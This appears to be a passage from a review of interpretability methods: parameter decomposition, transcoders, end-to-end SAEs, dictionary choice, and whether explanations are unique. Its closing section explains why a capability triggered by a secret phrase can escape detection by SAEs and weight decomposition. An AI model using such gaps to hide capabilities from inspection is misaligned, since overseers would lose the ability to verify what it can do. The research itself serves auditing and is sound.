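Parameter decomposition's clearest advantage is completeness, because the subcomponents and an explicit remainder add up exactly to the decomposed matrices. Even without the remainder, the prediction loss of Bushnaq and colleagues' model rises only from 2.71 to 2.72. But an explanation of one input uses only the subcomponents with high causal importance. Keeping only those raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

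It is less certain that the subcomponents are irreducible, because some took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along or against the read direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that favours subcomponents needed on fewer inputs.

A mechanism can also consist of several subcomponents, which the researchers then have to group. Their grouping method has a setting, α, that penalises large groups. Suppose two subcomponents are equally common, and each is important on a share *r* of the inputs where the other is. With *k* groups in total, merging them lowers the cost if

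α < (*r*/(1 − *r*))·(log₂*k*)/2

With 10,000 groups, this threshold is about 60 if *r* is 0.9 and about 6.6 if *r* is 0.5. An α of 20 would therefore merge a pair with an *r* of 0.9 but not a pair with an *r* of 0.5. The size of the units depends on the choice of α, much as it depends on dictionary size in an SAE. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and mostly interpreted single subcomponents.

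The evidence for uniqueness is weak. In runs with different seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for the two together. The combined measure is strict because it multiplies the two similarities for each pair, so a pair with 0.7 on both scores only 0.49. All three figures are well above those for untrained subcomponents, but none shows close agreement.

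This also weakens one argument that the method avoids feature splitting, which is that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match above 0.5 in the largest. If decompositions of different sizes agree as poorly as those with different seeds, many subcomponents have no match at all, and the figure would be low even if splitting occurred. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting, though it doesn't show that the same ones reappear.

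### Dictionaries trained on what the network computes

Transcoders, like SAEs, use a sparse dictionary of latents. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations from themselves, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its latents describe the layer's computation as well as its activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to several later layers.

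The latents a transcoder learns still depend on its dictionary size. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, and 57% of the latents in a 4,000-latent transcoder had more than one match in a 32,000-latent one.

A transcoder can also produce the right output through a computation that the network doesn't perform. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. Prediction loss rose by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original activations, as in training, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when it received activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Weight subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases, so they were less accurate than the best transcoders given original activations, but far more consistent.

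SAEs can also learn from their effect on the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and trained the SAE to keep the model's output probabilities close to the originals. A second version also had to match the activations in later layers. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they compared three SAEs with similar effects on the model's predictions:

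| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Much of an ordinary dictionary thus seems to reconstruct detail that has little effect on typical predictions. The SAE trained only on output gave similar predictions but produced quite different activations in later layers. The second version largely corrected this.

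Training on output can make it harder to find a unique set of latents. Braun and colleagues report that the latents of their output-only SAEs aren't robust across seeds. In tests by Bushnaq and colleagues, the average similarity between transcoders with different seeds was 0.81 when they were trained to match each layer and 0.44 when they were trained to match the final output. This is probably because some directions have no effect on the later layers. If n is one of them, decoder directions d and d + n have the same effect on the output, so training doesn't favor either. Comparing latents by their effects would count the two as the same unit.

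Groups of latents, or the subspaces they span, are another candidate unit. They suit circular features and regions that SAEs divide in different ways, but researchers still need a rule for forming the groups.

### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other methods or giving up the search for one correct dictionary. For tasks such as probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering, they recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that works best. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the best size in advance.

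The best dictionary size depends partly on the concept. A smaller dictionary may be better at detecting every word that starts with S, because absorption affects it less, but detecting a rare chemical element may require a larger one.

The SAE's design matters too. On SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts better than other designs, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. So a dictionary size that works well for one design may be a poor choice for another.

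For steering, even a well-chosen latent may have unpredictable effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how the scores of possible next tokens changed when the same latent was removed in many contexts. The study used three SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Few latents changed the scores in the same direction every time.

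The latents could still be units of the model despite this. A latent that helps to copy a word should favour whichever word the context supplies, so its effects should vary. Latents associated with facts had more regular effects, but these usually still covered several directions. To change which country the model assigns to a city, an automatic search also selected far more latents in the ReLU SAE (12,900) than in the TopK SAE (2,828).

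### Known and unknown concepts

Choosing a dictionary by its performance usually requires labelled examples, and a researcher who has them could train a simpler tool directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two approaches in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples.

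A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fit them but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team responded by giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It didn't abandon them, since they had helped to find flaws in datasets, and it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The result is stronger evidence about whether SAEs are useful than about whether their features are canonical, because harmful intent may be a combination of many of the model's units. In that case, no single latent should detect it, even in a perfect dictionary.

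Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar pattern when editing weights. They changed one subcomponent by hand so that their model completed emoticons with the letter "o". A small weight update trained on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. When trained on only ten examples, the update had fewer side effects on nearby text but more across the whole dataset. The researchers had also picked a task that suited their method.

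Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply to the negative results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept that SAEs may be a poor way to detect or change a concept researchers have already specified. Researchers can't train a probe when they don't know which concepts to look for, but an SAE can give them a list of candidates.

Discovery doesn't require canonical units. Researchers can check each candidate against new data, so a duplicate or a combination mostly wastes their time. Disagreement between training runs can even help, because a second run adds new candidates.

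### Several correct decompositions

After comparing runs with different seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues raise the possibility that they also disagree because no single set of components is correct. Networks may learn well partly because many different settings of the weights solve the same problem. Similarly, many sets of components may be equally faithful to one network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal states, and one algorithm could match different parts of those states.

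Some of this ambiguity comes from weak criteria. A network that detects when exactly one of *a* and *b* is true could compute "either, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". These algorithms give the same outputs, but their internal states may differ. If the network's only two hidden neurons represent "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", each has the same value when only *a* is true as when only *b* is. The second algorithm has to distinguish these cases, so the network isn't using it.

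Other ambiguities disappear with larger units. If a weight matrix copies a plane of activation space unchanged, it equals u·uᵀ + w·wᵀ for any perpendicular unit directions u and w in that plane. As with circular features, the plane could be a canonical unit even though the directions aren't.

Coarser units haven't so far resolved the disagreement in the language model. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared groups of subcomponents across runs, the average similarity was 0.32, hardly more than the 0.28 for single subcomponents. Better grouping might raise the similarity, so this result doesn't show that the decompositions can't be reconciled.

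The argument also depends on a standard for what counts as a correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training example, each built to give the right output on that example alone. It reproduces the training outputs perfectly but explains nothing about how the network works. Rival decompositions are evidence against canonical units only if they also pass tests that rule out decompositions like this one.

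Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation lets people predict and control the network.

### Ruling out a hidden capability

Some purposes, such as showing that a network lacks a dangerous capability, require a complete account of the network, however useful an incomplete account's units are for other tasks. The choice of units matters less here, because two complete and correct accounts must agree on what the network will do even if they divide it differently, so either could be used. Choosing a dictionary by its performance doesn't help, because nobody has examples of a capability that hasn't yet been observed.

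Bushnaq and colleagues try to make explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains one input and another set explains a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. They therefore search for harmful combinations of multipliers.

Their decomposition passes only a mild version of the test. They measured the change in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think some of this is harmless interference and that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

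A capability that appears only after a secret phrase is harder still. If the phrase never occurs in the data, an SAE may have no latent for what it triggers, because the relevant activations never occur either. The weights still contain the mechanism, so the subcomponents and the remainder together must include it. Researchers could inspect or delete the subcomponents that the model never uses on ordinary text. But no training input would train the method to isolate the mechanism, so it could also be mixed into subcomponents that the model needs.
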